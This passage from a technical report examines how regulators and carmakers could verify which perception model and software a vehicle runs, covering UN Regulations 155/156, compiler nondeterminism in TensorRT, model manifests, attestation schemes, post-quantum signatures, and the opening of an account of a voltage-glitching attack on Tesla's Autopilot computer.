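| Falsified parameters of key functions | Control access to data and code |
| Interception or replay of messages | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages the vehicle receives |
| Malicious messages inside the vehicle | Consider measures to detect them |
| Hardware added to intercept data | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

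The annex also mentions replacing an authorised sensor with an unauthorised one. For manipulated sensor data, it suggests comparing information from different sources, as a car can do with radar and LiDAR.

Peri and Wool's forged camera frames fit two rows of the table. The table calls for the vehicle to verify its messages if the frames are classed as an interception attack, which would mean using a MAC or an equivalent, but only for the manufacturer to consider detection if they are classed as malicious internal messages. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid the cost of authentication could argue for the second classification.

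The listed measures are compulsory only where they are relevant to a risk in the manufacturer's own assessment, and the manufacturer may use another appropriate measure if the listed one is insufficient or irrelevant. A manufacturer could justify doing little about an attack on the camera cable if it gave that attack the lowest risk level, as Kühr and colleagues did. The authority must refuse approval if the assessment omits a listed threat, but it has no fixed test for a forged frame or replaced model weights.

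Regulation 155 also requires vehicles to help detect attacks and analyse the data afterwards. The manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year. These duties could give it a reason to record which model was running, though the regulation doesn't specifically require this.

### How the rules stand in 2026

In November 2025, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations voted 42 to 0 to revise Regulation 156, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026) announced that the revision became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply the regulation. The revision changes the rules on the RXSWIN, which was previously optional for manufacturers. A working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs interprets the new text as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer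 assesses during an update, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for the approved system.

Officials are deciding how to write the identifier into the regulations for individual functions, including emergency braking, automated lane-keeping and driver assistance. The carmakers' association OICA doubts this adds much and warns of circular references between the regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The objection has some merit, because citing the same identifier in a second regulation gives an inspector no better evidence of what software the car contains.

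Access to the register is a more serious problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures* reports that Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval are expected to see it, because the text appears to give access only to that authority. If other authorities are not expected to see the register, an inspector in another country may have no way to look up what a valid RXSWIN stands for.

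The UN forum also adopted its first regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says it is built around a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The United Nations (2026) has circulated it as draft Regulation 185 with a six-month period for objections, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. A safety case depends on tests of a particular configuration, so it will need an exact record of that configuration, whatever identifier appears on the approval.

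China's mandatory standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires a management system, software identification and protection of update packages against alteration. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, is guidance and doesn't grant approval. Developers who follow it are expected to justify their confidence in the tools they use to develop a model, and a compiler that converts the model for the car's chip seems to be one of those tools.

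### Why the compiled model differs from the trained one

All these rules assume that someone can identify the approved software. This is difficult for a neural network because the file from training is usually not the file that runs in the car. Engineers train a network with 32-bit numbers and then compile it into an engine, a program made for one kind of chip. NVIDIA's developer guide for DRIVE OS, its operating system for cars, describes this conversion using TensorRT, the company's compiler.

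TensorRT removes unused layers, combines others and can quantise the network, which means storing its values with fewer bits. In a common 8-bit scheme, each value x becomes a whole number

q = round(x/s),

limited to the range from −127 to 127, where s is a scale that the engineers or the compiler choose. With s = 0.02, the value 0.337 becomes 17, which stands for 0.34. The largest value the scheme can represent is 127 × 0.02 = 2.54, so a 3.1 inside the network also becomes 2.54. Engineers often choose the scale by running sample images through the network. If all the samples come from daytime driving, headlights at night could produce values beyond the limit.

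*Demystifying TensorRT*, a 2021 study by Shafi, Rai and colleagues, measured how compilation affects a neural network's outputs. The team compiled each network three times on each of two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the more powerful AGX, which have the same GPU architecture. Two compiled versions of the same trained network could give different outputs for the same image, even when both were compiled on the same board.

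The table gives the share of 5,000 clean test pictures that three image classifiers got wrong, and the file sizes.

| Network | Error: trained | Error: NX engine | Error: AGX engine | Size in MB: trained / NX / AGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.72% | 45.10% | 45.16% | 232.56 / 120.11 / 120.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 55.18% | 35.76% | 35.90% | 44.65 / 22.5 / 52.49 |
| VGG-16 | 38.46% | 33.78% | 33.76% | 527.8 / 264.7 / 264.7 |

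The two ResNet-18 engines differ in accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, a net difference of seven pictures. For example, if one engine is right on 20 pictures that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 13 that the other gets right, their totals differ by seven although 33 answers have changed. The AGX engine is also more than twice the size of the NX engine, so a single reference hash cannot cover both boards.

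The compiled engines made fewer errors than the trained networks, which Shafi and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. That is unlikely to fully explain the result for ResNet-18, whose error fell by 19 points. A difference in how the two set-ups preprocessed the images could easily cause such a drop, and hashes of the weights alone would not reveal it.

### How two builds come to disagree

The main cause is how the compiler chooses its code. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) explains that TensorRT times several implementations of a layer and keeps the fastest. Small timing variations can therefore change the choice on the next build, and the new code may add the same numbers in a different order.

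The order of additions matters because a computer rounds after each one. Between 2,048 and 4,096, 16-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers. If the chip adds 1 to 2,048, the result of 2,049 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 again gives 2,048. If it adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050. Differences like this are usually harmless, but one can lower the confidence score for a pedestrian from 0.501 to 0.499, which removes the detection if the threshold is 0.5.

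More recent studies show that changing the library or chip can have the same effect. *DiFR* (2025) lists the version of NVIDIA's CUDA software, the type of GPU and the calculation code among the causes of different outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that calculations labelled as 32-bit often run in a format called TF32, which keeps only 10 bits of each input's fraction, unless engineers switch it off. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single GPU architecture for exactly repeatable results.

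The number of images the chip processes together may also affect the model's output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a language model's output for the same input generally changed when the input was run alongside others. A detector's output could likewise differ between testing and driving if engineers test it on single frames and the car processes frames from six cameras at once.

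However, the same study concluded that repeated runs of a finished program on NVIDIA GPUs give identical results unless the software uses a particular kind of operation that has become rare. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that, on Apple's M1 chip, two separate builds at the lowest optimisation level produced bit-identical outputs. Differences between builds therefore come from how the compiler works, and a carmaker can avoid them by choosing a different compiler or by building only once.

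A finished engine can give repeatable results without matching the trained network. For example, it could miss the same cyclist every time when the original network would detect them. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) makes this distinction for TensorRT.

### A manifest for one pedestrian detector

A manifest is a signed list of everything that determines the result, with a hash for each item. For a pedestrian detector on the front camera, it needs at least the following.

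| Item | What it determines | A failure if the manifest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The network that came out of training | Nobody can trace the engine back to its training records |
| Compiled engine | The weights and layer code that the chip runs | A later build loses detections close to the threshold |
| Pre-processing | Cropping, scaling and colour order | The network receives pictures with red and blue swapped |
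| Camera calibration | The direction that each pixel represents | The pedestrian appears at the wrong distance |
| Thresholds | The confidence needed to report an object | A change from 0.5 to 0.9 removes a pedestrian scored at 0.8 |
| Runtime library | The code that loads and runs the engine | An update changes the order of the additions |

The manifest should also name the chip and the number of frames it processes together, since either can change the output. Hashing the complete list gives one short fingerprint for the configuration, but the car should also keep the individual hashes, because the fingerprint alone doesn't show which item has changed.

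Camera calibration is easy to overlook, since it isn't part of the model. Suppose the camera sits h = 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length f of 2,000 pixels. If a pedestrian's feet appear n rows below the horizon, the distance is

d = hf/n.

A pedestrian 100 rows below the horizon in the image is 30 metres away. Suppose a workshop fits a second-hand ECU and leaves the previous car's calibration file on it, in which the horizon is 20 rows lower. The software then counts 80 rows and estimates the distance as 37.5 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 7.5-metre difference in about half a second. This error occurs even though the weights, engine and thresholds all have the correct hashes and the network has drawn its box in the right place.

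Each camera points in a slightly different direction, so the calibration file differs from car to car and no single reference hash fits the fleet. The shared manifest can instead contain the calibration procedure and the permitted limits. The workshop's tool then signs each calibration file together with the camera's identity, and the ECU rejects a file that belongs to another camera. This doesn't detect a camera that somebody has knocked out of position since its last calibration, because the file is unchanged. Only a comparison with the road or another sensor can reveal that error.

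If each car compiles its own inference engine, every car could end up with a different file, and none of those files would be the one that engineers tested. It is better to build one engine for each hardware version, test it and copy that exact file to every matching car.

### What a matching hash leaves to testing

A matching hash shows that the car has the file recorded in the register. Whether the test score applies to that file depends on what the engineers tested. If they tested the trained network in a data centre but registered the hash of the compiled engine, the hash can match in every car even though the score came from a different program.

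One remedy is to run both versions on the same recordings and compare their answers frame by frame, because versions with the same score can make different errors. Suppose each version makes 100 errors in 100,000 frames and they share 60 of them. Both score 99.9%, but the compiled version has 40 new errors, and if most of those involve pedestrians at night, it is the more dangerous of the two.

Perfect agreement on a large test set is strong evidence, but not proof. If the two versions agree on 100,000 independent and representative frames, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, or one disagreement every 18 or 19 minutes at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

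The simpler remedy is to run the full set of safety tests on the compiled engine, using the same chip and pre-processing as in the car. The safety argument would then no longer depend on whether the engine agrees with the trained network, because the tested program is the one drivers will use. Engineers would still want to compare the two to find compilation faults. At 24.4 milliseconds a frame, the speed of the Aachen team's detector, one test unit can process ten million frames in under three days.

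Regulation 156 could support this approach as written. A new build of the same weights is new software, and the manufacturer already has to consider whether old test results still cover the vehicle. The sensible default is to assume that they don't cover a new build until somebody has repeated the tests.

### Auditing the manufacturer or checking each car

The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls Regulations 155 and 156 "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Its staff assess the manufacturer's management systems and interview people involved. The authority that grants an approval must also test a vehicle of the type to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

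There is a good case that audits are enough without checking every car. Auditors can examine whether the engineers tested a new model properly, whether they understood what an update would affect and who was allowed to sign it. None of this can be determined from a hash sent by a car. Manufacturers must also protect their updates against tampering, so most cars should have the right software anyway. If every car were checked and 1% of a million reported a mismatch, mostly because of harmless repairs or interrupted updates, somebody would have to investigate 10,000 cases.

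Audits also depend on authorities working well together. Germany has reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK replied that this would have large consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, because a management system covers the whole organisation.

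But even an excellent audit can't show what software is in a particular car, and checking a sample is a weak substitute. If 200 cars out of 100,000 have altered software, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1,500. These figures assume that the inspector can recognise an altered car from its data. If the inspector reads only the RXSWIN and the altered software still returns the approved number, checking all 100,000 cars would find none of the altered ones.

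The manufacturer's records aren't conclusive either, because an authority that relies on them, as NHTSA may have to in the Tesla inquiry, can't independently confirm them.

Audits should therefore remain the main check on how a manufacturer tests and approves a model, and cars should supply evidence of which model they are running. That evidence is most worthwhile for functions that brake or steer. Regulation 156 reduces the additional work because it already requires a register that can hold the reference hashes and a standard port that inspectors can use to read data from the car. The manufacturer would add the manifest's fingerprint to the register and update it with every build, even when the RXSWIN stays the same.

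The car would then have to return the hashes of its own files in a report signed by protected hardware. Without the signature, altered software could return the approved hashes as easily as it returns the approved number.

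## Attesting which software and model a vehicle is running

Under Regulation 156, an inspector may have a register of approved hashes but, without attestation, no trustworthy way to check a car's software against it. In *Automotive Software Attestation*, a University of Michigan-Dearborn dissertation funded by the car-parts supplier Bosch, Kaster (2024) works out how cars could perform attestation with the small, slow chips inside most ECUs. The dissertation covers three forms, which differ in who does the checking.

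| Form | Subject of the check | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | An ECU's own software, before it starts | A protected core in the same chip | Timed on five microcontrollers |
| Remote attestation | All the ECUs in a car | An outsider, such as a regulator | Checking times for 14 kinds of controller |
| Peer attestation | Information from another ECU | The ECU that receives it | Simulation only |

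Kaster assumes an attacker who knows the method in detail and has one ECU on a bench. The attacker can switch its power on and off and rewrite its ordinary memory, and wants a technique that works remotely on other cars. In the remote case, the attacker may also control the car's network connection. The attacker can't control the hardware security module (HSM), a separate core with its own protected memory, or read its keys. Everything below depends on this last assumption, which the attack on Tesla's driver-assistance computer tests.

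### From the first code to a signed report

Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation usually work together in a fixed order:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs its root of trust, a small program in read-only memory (ROM).
2. Under secure boot, the ROM program checks the manufacturer's signature on the bootloader, the next program to run.
3. Under measured boot, the ROM program also hashes the bootloader and adds the hash to a protected register before the bootloader starts.
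4. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the perception program and its model.
5. An outside computer sends the car a random number as a challenge.
6. Protected hardware in the car signs the register's value together with the random number.
7. The outside computer checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register with reference values.
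8. Whoever depends on the car decides what to allow.

The register begins at a known value, and software can change it only by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. A toy version replaces each component's hash with a single digit c and computes the remainder of 10R + c after division by 97. Starting from zero, the components 3, 5 and 8 take the register to 3, then 35, then 67. If malware replaces the 5 with a 6, the register ends at 77.

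The malware can't undo this, because the previous program recorded the malware's hash before running it. The malware can add more values to the register, but it would have to find one that brings the register back to 67. Finding such a value is easy with remainders but impractical with a 256-bit hash. The car also sends the individual hashes, and the outside computer repeats the calculation to confirm that they produce the signed value.

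The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, as RFC 9334. The document defines standard names for the participants in attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In a car, the attester might be the driving computer, the verifier the manufacturer's server, and the relying party a regulator or the car's own brake controller.

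Keeping the last two roles separate is useful because a verifier can establish that a car has last year's detector, but whether that detector may still operate the brakes is a safety decision.

RFC 9334 also covers devices made of several computers. In its example, one module in a large network router collects evidence from the others and sends it to the verifier. A car's central gateway could do the same for its ECUs. The verifier then needs reference values from many suppliers. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists an early 2026 draft for a common format, which could mean a regulator doesn't have to write separate software for each carmaker.

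### A faster check at start-up

A brake controller has to work almost as soon as the car starts, and its hardware security module (HSM) is often too slow to check the whole memory in time. Kaster's sliced secure boot instead checks a different sample of the memory at each start.

The HSM treats the memory as a table with 64 columns, in which each row holds 64 neighbouring four-byte cells. When the ECU receives new software, the HSM computes one MAC for each column, using a key unique to that ECU. At every later start, it keeps the main processor off while it recomputes the MAC of one randomly chosen column and compares it with the stored one. With 64 columns, this check ran 9 times faster than a full check on Infineon chips and 23 times faster on Renesas chips. The speedup was less than 64-fold because the chips read neighbouring cells more efficiently than scattered ones.

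This works because useful malicious code usually occupies many cells in a row. A continuous piece of 64 cells or more touches every column, so any column will reveal it. An attacker could split the code into 11 pieces of 20 cells. If the pieces fall at random, the chance that the first check misses all of them is

((64 − 20)/64)¹¹ = 1.6%,

which agrees with Kaster's simulation. After three starts, the simulated chance was at most 0.03%. An attacker who could line up all the pieces in the same 20 columns would escape the first check 69% of the time. The HSM can therefore shift each row by a secret amount, so that the attacker doesn't know which cells belong together.

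Kaster also examined engine software that a tuning company had modified. The changes covered only 0.08% of the memory, yet every sample included at least one of them, even with 2,048 columns. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one example, and the tuners had no reason to hide their changes from such a check.

Sampling is poor at finding very small changes. If an attacker alters one cell, each start has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it, and the change has a 21% chance of going undetected for 100 starts. A perception model's confidence threshold may occupy one cell. Kaster recommends checking the most sensitive cells at every start. For perception, these should include the thresholds and the camera calibration.

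### Checking a whole car without seeing its software

A regulator may want to check a car's software, but carmakers don't want to hand over copies of it. Kaster's remote scheme avoids the need for copies by using a single value, which he calls a digital shadow, for the whole car.

The regulator sends the car a signed request with a random starting position. Each ECU computes a MAC over its entire memory, beginning at that position and wrapping round at the end. It then passes the result to the ECU above it in the network, which combines that result with its own. The unit that handles the car's outside connection sends the final value to the regulator. The regulator waits for this value before asking the carmaker, which keeps a digital copy of the car's software and keys, what the value should be. If the carmaker answered first, an attacker on the network could copy its answer into the car's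 reply.

An attacker might leave the original ECU connected to answer attestation requests while a second one controls the car. Kaster therefore adds each ECU's running time and fault codes to the report. An ECU that isn't in control should show a different running time from the others or record faults.

The table shows some of the times for checking an ECU's complete memory.

| Controller | Memory | Time |
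|---|---|---|
| Engine | 8 MB | 11 seconds |
| Radar | 4 MB | 134 seconds |
| Vision | 2,048 MB | 134 seconds |
| Vehicle computer (NXP chip) | 24,576 MB | 25 minutes |
| Vehicle computer (Renesas chip) | 32,768 MB | 36 minutes |
| Infotainment | 32,768 MB | 55 minutes |

Kaster either timed the check as a background task or assumed that it could use 10% of the processor. The ECUs work in parallel, so the car needs about as long as its slowest ECU. That exceeds the 30 minutes Kaster allows for a check in the field, though the delay hardly matters for a car parked overnight. A roadside inspector could check only the ECUs that matter for safety, and the radar and vision controllers in the table would finish in just over two minutes.

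A more serious limit is that the scheme compares the car with the carmaker's own record. If the carmaker installs an unapproved detector and updates its digital copy, the two values still match. The carmaker also has every key in the car, so it could compute a correct reply without contacting the car. The scheme is good at finding changes made by thieves, owners or workshops, but a regulator who suspects the carmaker needs something stronger. The carmaker could give the regulator the approved hashes before each update, and the driving computer could sign its report with a private key that never leaves the chip. The regulator would still see only hashes, so the software would remain secret.

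### Two seconds for a neural network

The same steps work for a neural network if the car treats the model as one more component and hashes everything in its manifest, including the compiled engine and the calibration. The main difference is size. Suppose a perception model has 4 GB of weights and the computer can hash 2 GB a second. The check then takes

4 / 2 = 2 seconds.

That speed requires dedicated hardware or a large share of a fast processor. At the rate of Kaster's vision controller, processing the same weights would take more than four minutes.

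A driverless taxi can stay parked for two seconds while its model is checked. A driver who wants to leave at once can do so, provided every function that depends on the unchecked model stays off. A car that accelerates gently at 2 metres per second squared covers four metres in those two seconds, and the driver can still steer, brake and see the reversing camera's picture. If emergency braking has to be available immediately, it could use a separate 20 MB detector, which takes 10 milliseconds to hash at the same speed.

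The simplest approach is to hash the model file in storage at start-up and then load it. Malware could replace the file between the two steps. The computer also has to read the 4 GB file twice, which can double the delay if storage is the bottleneck.

Hashing the weights as they load is better, because the computer reads the file only once and the hash covers the data that reached the AI chip's memory. Other software must not be able to write to that memory during loading, or the weights there could again differ from the ones that were hashed. The disadvantage is that, with a single hash for the whole file, the computer can't verify any of the weights until the last byte has arrived.

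Hashing the file in blocks removes that delay. The manufacturer divides the file into 4,000 blocks of 1 MB and signs a list of their hashes, which is only 128 kB. The car checks each block in half a millisecond as it arrives, so the first layers of the network can be ready before the last ones have loaded. If a check fails, the car knows which block is wrong and can fetch it again.

Checking the model in blocks also makes it practical to repeat the check while the car is driving. At 30 frames a second, checking one block per frame uses 1.5% of the time and covers the whole model every 133 seconds. Repeated checks matter more as drivers restart their cars less often, which Kaster expects with electric and autonomous vehicles. The order should be random, because with a fixed order, an attacker who knows that a block has just been checked also knows how long they can alter it undetected. Even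 so, a change to the model, including one caused by memory corruption, can do harm before the car checks the altered block.

Kaster's sampling could shorten the start-up check further. If the speed-up were the same as on the microcontrollers, the two-second check would take between 0.09 and 0.22 seconds. A sample would almost certainly reveal a retrained model, because retraining usually changes most of the weights, but it would probably miss a single altered weight. A sensible combination is to sample the weights and fully check the small settings files at start-up, then check every block while the car is moving.

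Attestation can also control access to the model. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that sends out an encrypted model and releases the key only after the device has proved its state. This prevents altered software from decrypting the approved model, but not from running a different one.

### How much one computer should believe another

In newer cars, software functions can move between computers, so a receiver can't always rely on its data coming from the same ECU as when the car left the factory. Kaster's peer attestation lets the receiver give each source a trust score from 0 to 1 and gradually reduce its reliance on a suspicious source.

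The score T is a weighted average of five ratings. An intrusion detector in the car and the manufacturer's security centre each have a weight of 5, distance on the network has 4, authentication 3 and past history 1. Each use of the data has a threshold R, which is 0.8 for functions with the highest safety rating and 0.6 for those with a moderate one. If T is at least R, the receiver relies on the source fully. Below that, its reliance falls to

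e^(23(T − R)).

In the simulation, a radar and a camera both measure the speed of a vehicle ahead travelling at roughly 80 km/h. An attacker makes the radar report 25 km/h. For the function with the highest rating, the error in the combined estimate fell from 45.8 km/h to 15.6 km/h after 2.1 seconds and 4.0 km/h after 4.1 seconds, as the receiver came to rely more on the camera. A simple assumed pattern for the intrusion detector determined how quickly the estimate recovered. Kaster describes the work as conceptual and has not tested it in a vehicle.

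The averaging also gives too little weight to cryptographic evidence. In Kaster's example, if the radar's authentication rating dropped to zero and nothing else changed, its score would fall only from 0.87 to 0.70. A function with the moderate rating would still rely on the radar fully. A function with the highest rating would reduce its reliance to 0.1, but because the radar is five times as precise as the camera, it would still supply a third of the estimate. If the radar measured 25 km/h and the camera 80 km/h, the estimate would be about 62 km/h.

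Adjusting trust gradually makes sense for an intrusion detector, which often raises false alarms. A failed MAC or attestation check is much stronger evidence, so the receiver should normally ignore a source that fails one if it has another source.

### When the check fails at speed

A failed check in a parked car is fairly easy to handle. Kaster proposes that the ECU run a full check using the manufacturer's signature, in case the first result was a reading error, and then try to repair any random memory fault. If neither helps, the ECU stays locked until somebody reprograms it. If the locked ECU is a perception computer, the driver could usually still drive the car with the automated functions off.

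If the check fails while the vehicle is moving, switching the model off may be more dangerous than continuing to run it. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in the ten seconds a distracted driver might need to take over, and a driverless car has nobody to take over. A failed check also does not show how dangerous the model is. One corrupted weight among a billion may have no noticeable effect, but an attacker's model may ignore every pedestrian.

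Some invented figures show what the decision depends on. Suppose that an abrupt shutdown on a motorway causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and that running a harmful model for another 30 seconds causes one once in 20 times. If a harmless fault adds almost no risk, continuing is safer as long as the share p of failed checks that involve a harmful model satisfies

p × 1/20 < 1/1,000,

or p < 2%. Most mismatches probably come from memory faults and interrupted updates, so p may well be below that. But a single coordinated attack on a fleet could raise it sharply, and a car can't tell from its own failed check whether other cars have the same problem.

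The best response therefore lies between the two extremes. The car can slow down, leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and ask the driver to take over. A driverless car needs a second computer, running its own checked model, to bring it to a safe place. Once the car has stopped, it shouldn't use the failed model again until somebody has repaired that model.

It is also hard to decide which part of the car should trigger a shutdown. In Kaster's example, the HSM in a brake controller detects altered memory while the car is moving, but it has no information about what the car is doing. If the HSM could shut down the controller, a fault in the HSM might do so in the middle of an emergency stop. The altered software could ignore the HSM if all it could do was request a shutdown.

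Kaster suggests that the HSM should secretly warn the other ECUs after a failed check. The HSM normally authenticates the controller's routine messages, and it would send the warning by authenticating them with a different key that means "compromise detected". The altered software doesn't have the keys, so it can't detect the warning and passes it on. The camera and radar then confirm that the road is clear, the engine controller limits the speed, and the steering controller confirms that the car isn't turning sharply. Another ECU cuts the power to the brake controller only after these steps.

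The plan is clever, but Kaster didn't build it, and it needs several other ECUs that are still trustworthy. It would be harder to carry out if the compromised ECU were the perception computer, because the car would need another way to confirm that the road is clear, such as a separate radar. RFC 9334 describes a hardware watchdog that restarts a device when fresh attestation results stop arriving. That is reasonable for a server, but a car travelling at speed needs a gentler response.

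### A car without a connection

A car can still check itself when it can't reach the manufacturer's server, such as in a tunnel or a remote valley. RFC 9334 allows a verifier inside the device, so the gateway could store signed reference values and check the driving computer at every start. The gateway needs its own secure boot, and it should run on a separate chip from the driving computer so that one break-in doesn't compromise both the attester and the verifier.

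A disconnected car can tell that its model was approved, but not whether the manufacturer has withdrawn it as faulty since the last connection. Kaster proposes a trust rating that falls at regular intervals and recovers when the car checks for updates, with different rates for different functions. For example, a car might keep emergency braking indefinitely but switch off hands-free driving after 30 days without a check.

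The limit should take effect only when the car is parked, and the driver should get plenty of warning. A short limit would let anyone who blocked the car's signal disable its functions, while a very long one would let an attacker keep a withdrawn model in use by blocking the signal. When a report is missing, the manufacturer's server can treat the car's software as "unknown" instead of assuming that the car still has the last software it reported.

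### The PSA Certified profile

In May 2025, PSA Certified, a security certification scheme for chips, published a set of requirements for driver-assistance computers. Arm's *ADAS SESIP Profile* (2025) covers the whole driving computer, including the main chip, and a laboratory can use it as the basis for an evaluation. The computer must:

- check all its driving software at start-up and enter a defined state if the check fails;
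- give evidence of its state, including its software versions, its hardware configuration and whether its debug ports are open;
- accept only authentic updates, include the perception model in them, and block a return to older versions except for recovery;
- protect the perception model's data and settings against alteration and theft;
- authenticate sensors and other parts of the car, and reject altered or replayed messages;
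- detect or prevent physical attacks.

For the last of these, the profile recommends hardware protection against glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power or clock to make it skip a step such as a signature check.

These are the right requirements for trusted perception, but a certified chip doesn't meet all of them. An appendix compares the profile with PSA Certified's existing certificates for a chip's root of trust. Those certificates cover secure start-up, updates and proof that the chip is genuine, but not evidence of the computer's current state or protection of the perception model. The developer of the complete system has to add both, so a carmaker that advertises a PSA Certified chip may still be unable to prove which detector is running.

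The profile also leaves important details to the developer, including what the computer does after a failed check and which specification it follows to protect the model. Two conforming computers could therefore behave very differently if a check fails at 100 km/h. A buyer should ask for the completed document as well as the certificate.

Its assumption that the computer is "under the control of the trusted user in a trusted environment" is optimistic for a car, because cars are parked unattended on the street and some owners want to unlock functions they haven't paid for. The requirement to resist physical attacks partly makes up for this.

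### Keys that have to last as long as the car

A car built in 2027 that lasts 15 years will still be checking signatures in 2042. Most of today's signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. An attacker with the manufacturer's private key could sign a malicious bootloader, and secure boot would accept it.

MACs and hashes are much less vulnerable, because quantum computers have no comparable shortcut against them. Kaster's start-up check uses AES keys and should remain secure. The signatures on new software, the signed requests in his remote scheme, and the certificates that cameras present under SPDM are more vulnerable.

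Official advice became more urgent in October 2026, when the US standards agency NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its final plan for moving to cryptography that should resist quantum computers. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, so NIST will advise against them even with longer keys. The timelines are for federal agencies, but NIST (2026) also recommends the document to technology providers planning their own transition.

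At the start of December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries affecting current cryptography. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports that US, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies called for faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and to begin with high-risk and critical systems. It also said it had assessed recent results from the AI company Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials saw no immediate threat, but the NSA wants systems that can change algorithms without a redesign.

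The NSA's advice is for national security systems and doesn't bind carmakers, but one of its warnings fits cars particularly well. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A car's boot ROM is a good example because the ROM program that checks the bootloader can't be updated on existing devices, as Bootlin's *The NIST’s new plan for digital signatures* points out. Old rules for legacy equipment may still allow such a device to verify RSA signatures, but they don't prevent forgery. The chip designer therefore has to choose the first signature method years before the car is sold.

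Hash-based signatures are a good choice for boot software. In the simplest version, the signer makes two secret numbers for each bit of the message and publishes their hashes. The signer then signs each bit by revealing the first number if the bit is 0 or the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare it with the published hash. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, so practical schemes combine thousands of sets under one public key. The NSA's current rules name two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, as the near-term choice for firmware, according to Encryption Consulting's *Establishing a Firmware Signing Framework for CRA Compliance*.

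The signer must never use the same set of secrets twice. A carmaker that signs a few hundred updates a year on well-guarded equipment can manage this. The requirement is a poor fit for a camera that signs a challenge at every start, because if its counter were reset, it would reuse secrets and allow forgeries.

Cameras would more naturally use ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose post-quantum signature. Its smallest version has signatures of 2,420 bytes and public keys of 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 bytes each for a common elliptic-curve method. A chain of three certificates and one signed reply would contain

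3 × (1,312 + 2,420) + 2,420 = 13,616 bytes

of keys and signatures, instead of 448. If the handshake uses a 400 kbit/s I2C control channel, which needs nine bits to send each byte, this takes about 0.31 seconds instead of 0.01. A driver waiting for the reversing camera might notice the delay. The ECU could store the certificates after the first start and request only a new signature, which would take about 0.05 seconds.

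The SPDM handshake can support a new algorithm, but both ends must implement it, and a camera that left the factory with only an elliptic-curve key can't switch by itself. Cameras with pre-shared keys avoid this problem because they don't need signatures.

Arm's profile calls for cryptography that can protect the computer throughout its working life, and notes that this cryptography may have to be upgradable. The boot ROM can't be upgraded, since its value as a root of trust comes from nobody being able to change it. A new design could put only a hash-based signature check in the ROM and leave every later signature method in software that the manufacturer can replace. The private key for the ROM check should stay offline and rarely be used, while a separate key signs routine updates. If somebody steals the routine key, the manufacturer can replace it without replacing the chip.

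## Tesla's driver-assistance computer and attackers with physical access

Kaster's attestation schemes assume that an attacker with an ECU on a bench can't read the keys in its protected hardware. In December 2023, three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin showed that this assumption can fail. Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob attacked Autopilot, the computer that runs Tesla's driver-assistance software. They used voltage glitching, which means briefly lowering a chip's supply voltage to make it malfunction. They presented the results at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg.

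### What the Berlin team obtained

According to the abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the team gained root access (full control of the operating system) and could extract any code and user data. They also extracted the computer's unique key, which Autopilot uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. The user data included a deleted video from a previous owner, with GPS coordinates, according to SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*.

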